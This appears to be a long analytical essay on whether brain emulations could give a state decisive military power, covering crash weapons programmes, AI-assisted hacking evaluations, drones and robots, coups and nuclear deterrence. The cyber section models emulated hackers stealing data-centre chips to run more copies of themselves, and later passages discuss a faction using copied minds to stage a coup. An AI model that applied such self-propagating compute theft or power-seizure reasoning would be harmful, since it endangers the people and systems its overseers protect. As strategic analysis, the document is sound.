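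One measure of compression is the length of a peacetime programme divided by the length of the crash programme. The result depends heavily on which peacetime programme is used. GAO now puts the average time for a major American programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. The table uses the lower average of 132 months (11 years), for programmes that have already delivered. The atomic bomb programme took 36 months, which gives a ratio of 3.7.

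| Programme | Months to first unit or first use | Compression against today's American average | Compression against a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 36 | 3.7 | 2.0 (Britain's first bomb) |
| P-51 | 22 | 6.0 | 2.0 (the Spitfire) |
| Proximity fuze | 29 | 4.6 | No good match |
| Polaris | 47 | 2.8 | 1.6 (the Navy's earlier schedule) |
| V-2 | About 100 | 1.3 | About 1 (the American Redstone) |

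The comparison with today's average flatters the crash programmes. A modern fighter contains far more equipment and software than a Mustang, and a fuze is only one component of a weapon. The closer matches are more informative, though each has its own faults:

- Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, 69 months later. The Manhattan Project took 35 months to reach its first test. Britain spent much less, but it already knew that a bomb would work and employed scientists who had been at Los Alamos.
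- The Spitfire took 44 months from its contract in December 1934 to its first squadron in August 1938. The Mustang took 22. Britain was already rearming in the 1930s, so a truly relaxed programme might have taken longer.
- Polaris took 47 months, against roughly 74 under the schedule that the Navy had before Sputnik. Schedules tend to slip, so the true saving may have been larger, but the missile that entered service was also less capable than the one first planned.
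- The US Army developed the Redstone missile between 1950 and 1958 with many of the V-2's own engineers, and took about as long as Germany had. They had the V-2 to build on, which makes the German programme look slower than it was.

Ukraine's drones are not in the table because an ordinary procurement office would probably never have started a programme for a modified racing drone. Ukraine fielded them quickly mostly by choosing a weapon that needed little development.

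### How well the analogy holds

Most of these programmes are famous because they succeeded, so an average taken from them overstates how much time crash programmes save. Suppose governments run twenty crash programmes. Ten save no time, six take half as long as usual and four take a quarter as long. The average programme then takes 70 percent of the normal time, but a historian who studied only the four that saved the most time would report a fourfold compression.

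Failures are easy to find outside the standard list. The United States spent fifteen years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961, and the reactor never powered a flight. That project also had priority and able engineers, so a state could not count on them to produce a result like the Mustang's.

A second difference is that the wartime programmes added factories, materials and money as well as scientists. The Manhattan Project went from a plan on paper to 125,310 employees in under two years, and most of them built or ran plants. A state that added only emulated physicists would reproduce just the project's research, which took 4 percent of the budget. It would shorten its programme as much as the wartime ones did only if it also paid for the plants and accepted the waste.

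Yet none of these programmes employed anyone who thought faster than normal, so they cannot show how far such people might compress one. They mainly shortened the physical work, by building early and running several attempts at once, while emulations would shorten the thinking. Those savings affect different terms in the formula, which adds physical time to thinking time divided by its speedup, so a state could have both. For the atomic bomb, subtracting the generous estimate of eight months from the 35 that led to the first test would raise the compression against Britain from 2.0 to about 2.6. For the Mustang, fitting the better engine as soon as possible would have halved the wait for the version that mattered most. Combined with the twofold gain over the Spitfire, that suggests a compression of about four, but only if the idea had come at once and nothing else had caused a delay.

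The successful cases therefore suggest that all-out effort shortens a programme by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, and that unlimited fast thinkers could have raised this to perhaps 2.5 to 4. The V-2 shows that the gain can also be close to nothing. None of the cases comes near the twentyfold pace that Shulman and Armstrong used as an illustration. Even if compressed by a factor of four, the average American weapon programme would take 33 months to reach its first units, and building an arsenal would take longer.

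## Could emulated hackers gain the advantage first?

Hacking is the military work in which a lead in emulation would probably help soonest, because it needs no factory and few physical tests. Even the quickest wartime programmes for a new bomb or fighter took about two to three years to reach combat, but hackers can start work on the day their computers are ready. The blogger pimpale similarly writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. Hackers can also test an attack on a copy of a program and often learn within seconds whether it worked, whereas a missile engineer may wait months for the next flight. Once one emulation has written a working tool, all its colleagues can have it at almost no cost.

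A lead in hacking would still be unlikely to win a war by itself. The best-known cyberattacks in past conflicts mostly disrupted the defenders for hours or days. AI models also already do much of the work of hacking for far less than an emulation would cost.

### Which parts of the work would go faster

| Part of the work | What speed adds | What copies add | What the hackers still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
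| Finding flaws | Faster progress on the hardest ones | A great deal, because the search divides cleanly | A copy of the target's software, which may be secret |
| Gaining access | Little | More targets tried at once | A connection to the network, or somebody's mistake |
| Staying unnoticed | Quick reactions when defenders start looking | A watcher for every network | How carefully the defenders look |
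| Causing an effect | Quicker planning | Many targets hit at the same moment | Knowledge of the target's equipment, and often a replica to rehearse on |

Some flaws give no quick feedback. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break unwritten rules about how they should behave. For example, a payroll system might let clerks approve their own pay rises. Nothing crashes, so automated tools rarely detect these flaws, and somebody has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong.

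Hackers spend much of the remaining time waiting. Those who cut off electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Those who wiped the systems of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023 had got in by May. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time the hackers spent thinking. Suppose an operation takes three months of thinking and four months of waiting for people to make mistakes or for useful information to pass through the network. Hackers running at five times real time would cut the total from seven months to 4.6, and hackers a thousand times faster would still need about four. But fifty emulations could prepare fifty such operations at once. For this kind of work, copies would probably be more useful than speed, whereas the earlier arithmetic suggested the reverse for research on a single problem.

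### If computing power is easy to steal

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of emulation depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If computing power is easy to steal, a few emulated hackers can break into a data centre, run more copies of themselves on its chips and send the copies to attack the next one. They could also erase any emulations already running there without damaging the hardware. No state could then be sure of keeping its emulated workforce, and each would have a reason to strike first. Eckersley and Sandberg, who title one of their scenarios "The Attacker Always Wins", think emulation would be more likely to destabilise world politics under these conditions.

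Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors. A state could then run only as many emulations as its own or rented chips allowed. Its emulated workforce would grow no faster than its data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

A simple model shows when theft would feed on itself. Let $N$ be the number of emulated hackers running on stolen chips. Each one captures $a$ chips a month and needs $m$ chips to run, and owners take back stolen chips at a rate $\delta$ (delta) per month. Then

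$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(\frac{a}{m} - \delta\right) N .$$

The stolen workforce grows only if $a$ is greater than $\delta m$. Suppose each hacker captures 100 chips a month and $\delta$ is 0.5. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips, the workforce halves about every six weeks, and each hacker would have to capture more than 10,000 chips a month for it to grow. If an emulation needs only 15 chips, the workforce doubles every three and a half days.

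The first emulations would therefore be poorly suited to this kind of explosion. The chips running each one would also have to be close together, because they constantly exchange signals and light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in one 0.1-millisecond step. Thieves would have to take over most of a large data centre, which its owner would notice. They could not run an emulation on a few chips in each of a thousand offices.

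This supports another of Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower then and its effects more gradual. In the equation, slower processors mean a larger $m$. Eckersley and Sandberg are less confident that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would help. Doing so would make the first emulations more numerous, but the first scan would cost perhaps $4 billion, so a large starting population looks unlikely anyway.

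Their advice on secrecy also depends on security. They think publishing the technology makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They lean towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software. A state that followed this advice would give up most of its lead, which is the opposite of the secret crash programme Shulman described.

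*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion thread on a science-fiction forum, raises the possibility that highly capable AI will arrive before emulations and be able to hack them fairly easily. A copy of a leading AI model needs far fewer chips than an early emulation, so anyone with a few stolen machines would use them to run AI. The runaway theft that Eckersley and Sandberg feared is more plausible for AI than for early emulations.

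### What cheap, fast attackers did in 2026

Tests of AI models are the closest available evidence on what a large emulated hacking force might do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on mock networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one that imitates a company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. An emulated expert running at five times real time could finish in four hours, for roughly $160,000. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, later became the first to complete both of AISI's mock networks from start to finish. Even if a successful run cost a hundred times as much as the Opus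 run, the total would be about $8,500, or roughly 5% of the cost of the emulation.

No defenders watched these mock networks, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results are therefore better evidence about planning and finding flaws than about staying unnoticed, where a careful human mind might still be useful.

Real software had many serious flaws too. Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand of them in widely used programs. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

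Repairs lagged far behind. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source code, and they had fixed 75 by late May. Many of the reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with help from another Claude model. A state with many emulated programmers could presumably protect its own systems in the same way, while rivals with fewer skilled workers fell behind.

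Publishing a security fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If a leading state's hackers find a flaw in software that everybody uses, the state must therefore choose between publishing a fix, which protects its citizens but gives away the flaw, and keeping the flaw secret to use as a weapon. Secrecy leaves its citizens vulnerable if somebody else finds the same flaw. The state could quietly fix only its own military's copies, but that would not protect its banks and power companies.

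Any lead in hacking ability may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best model with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI had earlier put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from hostile actors.

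The seven-month gap is a weaker guide to how long a secret programme could keep its lead, because AI companies sell access to their models and publish much of what they learn, which helps others catch up. A government that kept its emulated hackers hidden might stay ahead for longer. But a rival would not need its own emulations to close the gap in hacking, because it could download an AI model. The leader would therefore gain only to the extent that its emulations were better than the AI that everyone else had.

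### What proofs can protect

Fixing most of a program's flaws may not keep an attacker out. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owners fix 95. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the remaining five, the chance of finding at least one is 41 percent.

Formal verification can remove a whole class of flaws at once. Engineers state a property a program should have, such as never crashing, and prove mathematically that it holds for every permitted input. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Verifying a program this way used to take experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes'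 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The guarantees are narrow, covering only 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries, and only inputs below 64 megabytes. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers use, with a mathematical model in place of the Linux operating system. A library that passes could still have other bugs.

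Researchers are already extending the method to more common machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete program for 64-bit x86 chips, the type in most servers and personal computers. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. Leip's team used leading AI models guided by human experts.

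As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof holds only for the specification and the model of the world it uses. If a payroll system's specification does not forbid clerks from approving their own pay, the system can be proved correct and still allow it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method for reasons similar to Anthropic's, but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that such systems can still have bugs. Emulated engineers might help write good specifications, which requires understanding what an organisation wants. Proofs about software will not, however, stop an employee from being tricked into giving away a password.

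On this evidence, attackers have the advantage for now, but defenders have better long-term prospects. Once a flaw is fixed, it stays fixed in every updated copy of the program, and a proved property stays proved until somebody changes the code. But armed forces keep equipment for decades, so they will still be running unproved software long after the tools exist to replace it. An emulated hacking force would do the most damage if it arrived while that software was still in use. If the first human emulation is twenty years away, as Schons guesses, much of that period may be over by then.

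### What cyberattacks have done in war

Ukraine provides the longest record of cyberattacks alongside a conventional war. Russia first invaded in 2014. Western governments or Ukraine have attributed all the attacks in the table to Russian hackers.

| Attack | Immediate effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Engineers switched it back on by hand within about six hours |
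| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malicious software wiped computers in Ukraine, then spread worldwide | Companies rebuilt their systems over days or weeks |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems failed about an hour before the full-scale invasion | Ukraine used other links, and Starlink satellite terminals began arriving within days |
| Electrical substations, April 2022 | None, because defenders found the software in time | The power stayed on |
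| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million customers lost mobile service | The company restored service within days |

NotPetya was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history, causing more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. But it did not weaken Ukraine's army in any lasting way, and it also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Russian missiles and drones did much more, disabling almost half of Ukraine's energy system by late November 2022, according to its prime minister. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace, while a technician can restore a wiped computer from a backup in an afternoon.

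The effects fade because people respond. They disconnect infected machines, switch to manual controls, restore saved data and close the gap that let the attackers in. Suppose an attack disables a fraction $D$ of a system and defenders restore half of what is still broken every $h$ days. The total loss, counted in days of complete outage, is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{D\,h}{\ln 2}.$$

If an attack disabled 80 percent of an army's supply computers and defenders halved the remaining damage every three days, the army would lose the equivalent of about three and a half days of the computers' work.

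Emulated hackers might do better than this record suggests, because past attackers were short of skilled people. A force with twenty independent ways into the same system could use them one after another and, by the same arithmetic, delay the army by about 69 days. It could also attack power, telephones, railways and banks together, so that none could be used to help repair the others. No country has faced an attack like that. But after the second or third attack, defenders would probably cut the system off from outside networks instead of repairing it again, and fall back on paper and radio, which are slower but would keep supplies moving.

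Cyberattacks are therefore most useful when a physical attack comes while the defenders are still recovering. The Viasat attack disrupted Ukrainian communications just as Russian troops crossed the border, but Russia's ground forces then failed to take Kyiv. A state with better hackers but ordinary troops would also struggle to turn such a disruption into a military victory.

### Networks with no outside connection

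Many of the most important military systems have no link to the internet, but hackers can still reach them, as the Stuxnet worm showed. Stuxnet, widely thought to be American and Israeli work, got into Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

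Isolating a network removes most of what makes hacking fast, because attackers can't try something, see what happens and try again. They need a person, a portable device or a tampered part to cross the gap, and any news of the result may have to come back the same way. If each exchange takes two weeks, a hacker running at five times real time experiences ten weeks of waiting. The attackers may also have to spend time rehearsing on real equipment, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did with centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Nuclear command systems are among the best-protected isolated networks, and attacking them would carry a much greater risk of war.

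Even a hidden way into such a network would be hard to use as a threat. pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that stop working when rivals learn of them. Most cyberweapons are the second kind. If a government announced that it could switch off a rival's air defences, the rival would search for the flaw, and a vague claim might not frighten anyone. To get much from the weapon, the government would have to use it, probably only once, and have forces ready to move before the defenders recovered.

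Hackers could do more for a state's technological lead in peacetime. Between March and December 2020, Russian intelligence spied undetected on several American government departments through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. Emulated hackers with the same patience could steal a rival's research, or spoil some of its experiments so subtly that its scientists assumed the mistakes were their own. If the sabotage wasted one month of work in every ten, a rival that had been two years behind would need another 2.7 months to reach the leader's current position. The gain would be modest, and the rival's hackers would be trying to do the same to the leader.

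## Could emulated minds run drone and robot forces?

An emulation could probably do most of a drone pilot's job, but an early one would cost far more than a person and depend on the same fragile link to the aircraft. In Ukraine, drones are scarcer than pilots, and jamming probably stops more attacks than pilot error does. Small onboard computers already help drones cope with jamming. An emulation would be more useful commanding many machines than flying one.

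### What a pilot does, and what is scarce

Ukraine's most common attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles that show the drone's camera feed. The pilot steers, identifies the target and decides how to strike, while a spotter watches feeds from other cameras and a technician looks after the equipment. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), almost all of nine top pilots credited the highest scores to knowledge of tactics, Russian countermeasures and electronics, not fast reflexes.

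A drone pilot's skill greatly affects whether a mission succeeds. A Ukrainian trainer interviewed in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025) estimated that the best pilots succeed on 70 to 80 percent of missions, average ones on 40 to 50 percent, and some new ones on only 20 percent. The best pilots are also scarce. *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (Korshak, 2026) reports that Ukraine concentrated its top units against the supply lines to Crimea, which suggests that it had too few to cover the whole front.

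Drones are scarcer still. Estimates of Ukraine's FPV production in 2026 range from 6 to 7 million (Zakharchenko 2026, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*) to 8 to 9 million (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Pilots and commanders quoted in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* think the country has 25,000 to 40,000 active drone pilots. That is 150 to 360 FPVs per pilot per year, or less than one a day. Even if only a third of the pilots fly FPVs, each has at most about three a day, though a sortie can take as little as 15 minutes. In June, a senior defence official said that four million drones a year was not close to enough for the targets the army finds (Korshak 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*).

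The best figures on why attacks fail come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) by Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The table uses his figures and assumes that the categories do not overlap.

| Result of a sortie | Share | Could a better pilot change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% | |
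| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% | Sometimes |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% | No |
| Lost to the team's own side's jamming | About 3% | No |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% | Rarely |
| Everything else, including pilot error and dead batteries | Up to 10% | Often |

A pilot who never made a flying mistake would therefore have raised this team's success rate from 43 percent to 53 percent at most. Aces probably do better than that by avoiding some of the jamming. The trainer said that Russian units often switch on their jammers only after they notice a drone, so a pilot who hits on the first pass may do so before the jamming starts.

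### What copying an ace would add

If every pilot performed like an ace, with a success rate of about 75 percent instead of 43, the same drones would hit about 1.7 times as many targets. But Ukraine has gained more by buying more drones. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025.

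Copying would also remove the training delay. A new FPV pilot spends close to two months at a flight school, and one Ukrainian brigade then expects about three months of supervised flying. A copy of an expert pilot could start immediately, and its operators could replace it with a rested copy whenever it got tired. Copies would know each other's habits very well, which should make it easier to coordinate an attack by several drones.

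Emulated pilots would reduce the loss of skilled people only modestly, because human pilots already sit up to 10 kilometres from their drones and survive when a drone is destroyed. But Russia prioritises killing these pilots, and it could not kill an emulated pilot who had a backup somewhere safe.

A copied ace's knowledge would also go out of date. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how quickly battlefield technology changes, and a pilot saved in January might not recognise the jammers in use by June. The copies would have to keep learning, and what one learned would not automatically reach the rest. They would also share weaknesses, so if Russian crews worked out how one copy tended to approach a target, they would know how thousands of others did too.

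Early emulations would cost too much to use as ordinary drone pilots. At $40,000 an hour, a 15-minute sortie would use $10,000 of computing to deliver a drone that costs about $500. With a 75 percent success rate, each hit would cost $14,000. Jajcay's team had a 43 percent success rate and spent about $1,200 on drones per hit, not counting wages. An emulation would match that only if its price fell to about $1,500 an hour. One running at five times real time might fly five drones by switching between them, which would raise the break-even price to about $7,400 an hour. There would also be too few of them. The world's forecast stock of AI chips at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations, enough to replace at most a fifth of Ukraine's pilots if each flew one drone.

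### When the signal is slower than the mind

An emulation that needs 20,000 chips cannot fly on a drone. At roughly 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 14 megawatts. The emulation would have to stay in a data centre, receive the drone's video over a link and send commands back. If the camera and the link together add a delay $L$, and a person takes a time $R$ to react, an emulation running at $v$ times real time responds in

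$$T = L + \frac{R}{v}.$$

The table assumes that $R$ is 250 milliseconds, a typical human reaction time. The delays are illustrative, but the one for a geostationary satellite could not be much shorter, because the satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up and a signal takes nearly half a second to travel up and down twice.

| Link | Delay from camera and link | Person | Emulation at 5 times real time | Emulation at 1,000 times real time |
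|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link, 10 km | 30 ms | 280 ms | 80 ms | 30 ms |
| Low-orbit satellite | 100 ms | 350 ms | 150 ms | 100 ms |
| Geostationary satellite | 550 ms | 800 ms | 600 ms | 550 ms |

A person 10 kilometres from the drone would respond in 280 milliseconds, faster than any emulation working through a geostationary satellite, however quickly it thought. An emulation working through a low-orbit satellite would respond sooner than the person, but no speedup can save more than the 250 milliseconds a person takes to react. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers about six metres in that time, which can decide whether it hits a moving truck. An interceptor closing on another drone at 100 metres a second would cover 25 metres. For most other attacks, a fast mind would gain more from having 75 minutes of its own time to plan a 15-minute sortie.

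Losing the signal is a bigger problem than delay. FPV drones often lose contact near the ground, where hills and buildings block the radio, so pilots sometimes climb, aim at the target and let momentum carry the drone into it. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that Ukraine's control signals have kept working despite Russian jamming, but that the video link remains vulnerable. An emulated pilot would need that video as much as a human pilot does.

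Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming, and their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent by September 2026, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But the trainer put their success rate at 40 to 50 percent at best, because shellfire, wind, power lines and other drones can break the cable. The cable also reaches only about 30 kilometres, so somebody would have to set up a ground station for it near the front, and that station would need its own link to the data centre.

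### A cheaper answer to jamming

A small computer on the drone can take over when the signal fails. The pilot picks a target, the software locks on to it, and the drone finishes the attack without help. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software recognises targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone could fly its last 40 seconds without a link. CSIS also estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three or four times as likely to succeed. If that held for a new pilot with a 20 percent success rate, the rate would rise to 60 to 80 percent, about the same as an ace's.

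Ukraine has tried to buy this kind of guidance in bulk. Breaking Defense (2025) cites analyst Kateryna Bondar's estimate that the army wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 percent. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* described the current technology as "task-level autonomy", in which software handles jobs such as tracking and final approach but does not run the whole mission.

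That limit is already changing. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. These drones may not reliably tell military targets from civilian ones, but an army that only wants to hit trucks on a known supply road has little reason to pay for an emulated pilot.

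### Where a human-like mind might be worth its cost

Command is the most promising use of emulated minds in these forces. If one emulated officer directed 1,000 drones and ground robots, the $40,000 an hour would come to $40 an hour per machine. A half-second delay would not matter to an officer deciding which village to defend, and software on each machine could handle the steering. A general AI model might do the same job for much less money, so the case for an emulation again depends on whether generals trust a copied officer more than the model.

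Emulations might also be useful where robots meet civilians. A robot at a checkpoint may have to work out whether a man walking towards it wants help, wants to surrender or means to attack. Software trained to recognise tanks is little use for that, but the robot could stop and call an emulated supervisor, who could talk to the man and judge his answers. If the link failed, the robot would have to wait or act on its own, and an enemy could jam the link to bring this about.

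Most ground robots carry supplies or casualties. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that such jobs make up about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, and combat about 2 percent. These jobs can be very slow. In March 2026, a robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. An emulated driver for that trip would have cost $480,000. It would make more sense for the robots to drive themselves and call an emulation when they got stuck.

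Maintaining drones takes manual work as well as knowledge. FPV pilots often have to swap antennas or radios in a dugout to get around a new jammer. An emulated ace could tell a human technician which part to change, but the technician would have to be on site until robots can do such work.

### Could machines hold territory without soldiers?

In Shulman's 2008 scenario, emulations control robots and watch the population. This raises the possibility that a small state, or a faction within one, could hold territory with hardly any troops. Ukraine has moved some way in that direction, with machines increasingly holding its front line (Livingstone 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*). Its ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*).

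Robots have had less success at taking ground. Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers in an attack that Russian sources placed near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among the robots' equipment. Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack of the same size could succeed. If so, the number of robots produced would matter more than the quality of the minds controlling them.

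Machines also need many people to support them. About 80,000 Ukrainians take part in drone operations, and even if emulations replaced every pilot, 40,000 to 55,000 people would still have to prepare, launch, repair and supply the drones. Weather can also ground much of the force at once. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) reports that when fog covered part of the Donetsk region for nine hours on 13 November, Ukrainian drone sorties fell by half and Russia attacked with armoured vehicles and infantry. A state with no infantry would have had few other defences.

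A small state could probably afford the drones. Ukraine's front is about 1,000 kilometres long, so 8 million FPVs a year comes to 8,000 per kilometre. At that rate, 100 kilometres of front would need 800,000 a year, costing about $400 million, only slightly more than running one emulation. This is a low estimate, because Ukraine also has artillery and a large army. Parts might be harder to get than money. Many Ukrainian units use the same Chinese components, and a small state whose supplier stopped selling to it would run out of drones within weeks or months, depending on its stocks.

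Ground robots need constant replacement too. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The 4,000 figure may be inflated, since the Ukrainian General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. But robot losses could plausibly have this effect, and an army without soldiers could not respond that way.

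Controlling a population would take far more minds than defending a line. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents, or 20,000 for a city of a million. If robots did the patrolling and each needed a human-like mind only 5 percent of the time, the city would still need 1,000 emulations, costing $350 billion a year. Running them faster would help less than usual, because residents talk at ordinary speed.

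If emulations were much cheaper, there would be a real danger of a faction using them to stage a coup. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a faction that relies on them needs the cooperation of thousands of people. A faction that used copies of one emulated person would need that person's loyalty, plus enough technicians and factory workers to keep the machines running. Those workers could still strike or sabotage the robots, but they would have less power to stop a coup than an army would.

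### Older weapons still work

Drones matter much more now than in 2011, when Shulman and Armstrong argued that older weapons could offset a rival's advantage in drones. Drones now cause perhaps 60 to 70 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. But much of the evidence still supports their argument. Jajcay found that a mortar crew could hit a target within five minutes for less than $100 a shell, in the dark and through jamming. He could not remember his drone team striking anything beyond a mortar's range.

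Defences also stop most long-range drones. Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine brought down about 82 percent of the 6,421 that Russia launched in November 2026. A study by the British think tank RUSI found that only about a tenth of Ukraine's strike drones reach well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Better pilots might find more gaps, but the defender could add more guns and interceptors.

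Emulated engineers would probably change this balance more than emulated pilots. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, manufacture and adapt drones quickly central to battlefield effectiveness. A state that redesigned its drones every week while its rival took three months might keep ahead of each new jammer, if its factories could retool that fast. Even then, a nuclear-armed rival that was losing the drone war could still threaten the leading state's cities with missiles designed decades earlier.

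## Could faster research defeat nuclear deterrence?

Faster research would probably let a leading state threaten more of a rival's nuclear weapons, but there is little reason to think it could reliably threaten all of them. Shooting down 95 percent of an enemy's aircraft is enough to win control of the sky, but a rival that loses 95 percent of its 300 nuclear missiles still has 15, each of which could wreck a city. A nuclear-armed rival is therefore the hardest test of any claim to superiority, because it can be losing on every other measure and still inflict a loss few leaders would accept.

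Greater wealth does little to overcome nuclear deterrence. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth. Yet the richer side can rarely force Russia or North Korea to give way on anything it cares about deeply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani were discussing AI, but most of their reasons apply equally to emulated researchers because they concern physical things such as oceans, trucks and missiles.

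### What an attacker would have to destroy

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the arsenals as of January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed | Long-range land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
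| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324, in silos and on trucks | 13 | 60 bombers |
| China | 620 | About 34 | About 343 in silos and 132 on trucks | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | None | 4 | None |

India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

A second-strike force survives by being hard to destroy, hard to find or able to leave before an attack arrives. Silos are underground shafts so strong that only a near-direct hit destroys the missile inside. Attackers know where silos are, but not always which ones hold missiles. Kristensen and Korda assign only about 150 warheads to China's 320 newest silos, so an attacker who could not tell which were armed would have to hit them all. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. Missile submarines can stay underwater for months.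 Britain relies entirely on these submarines and always keeps at least one at sea, with about 40 warheads.

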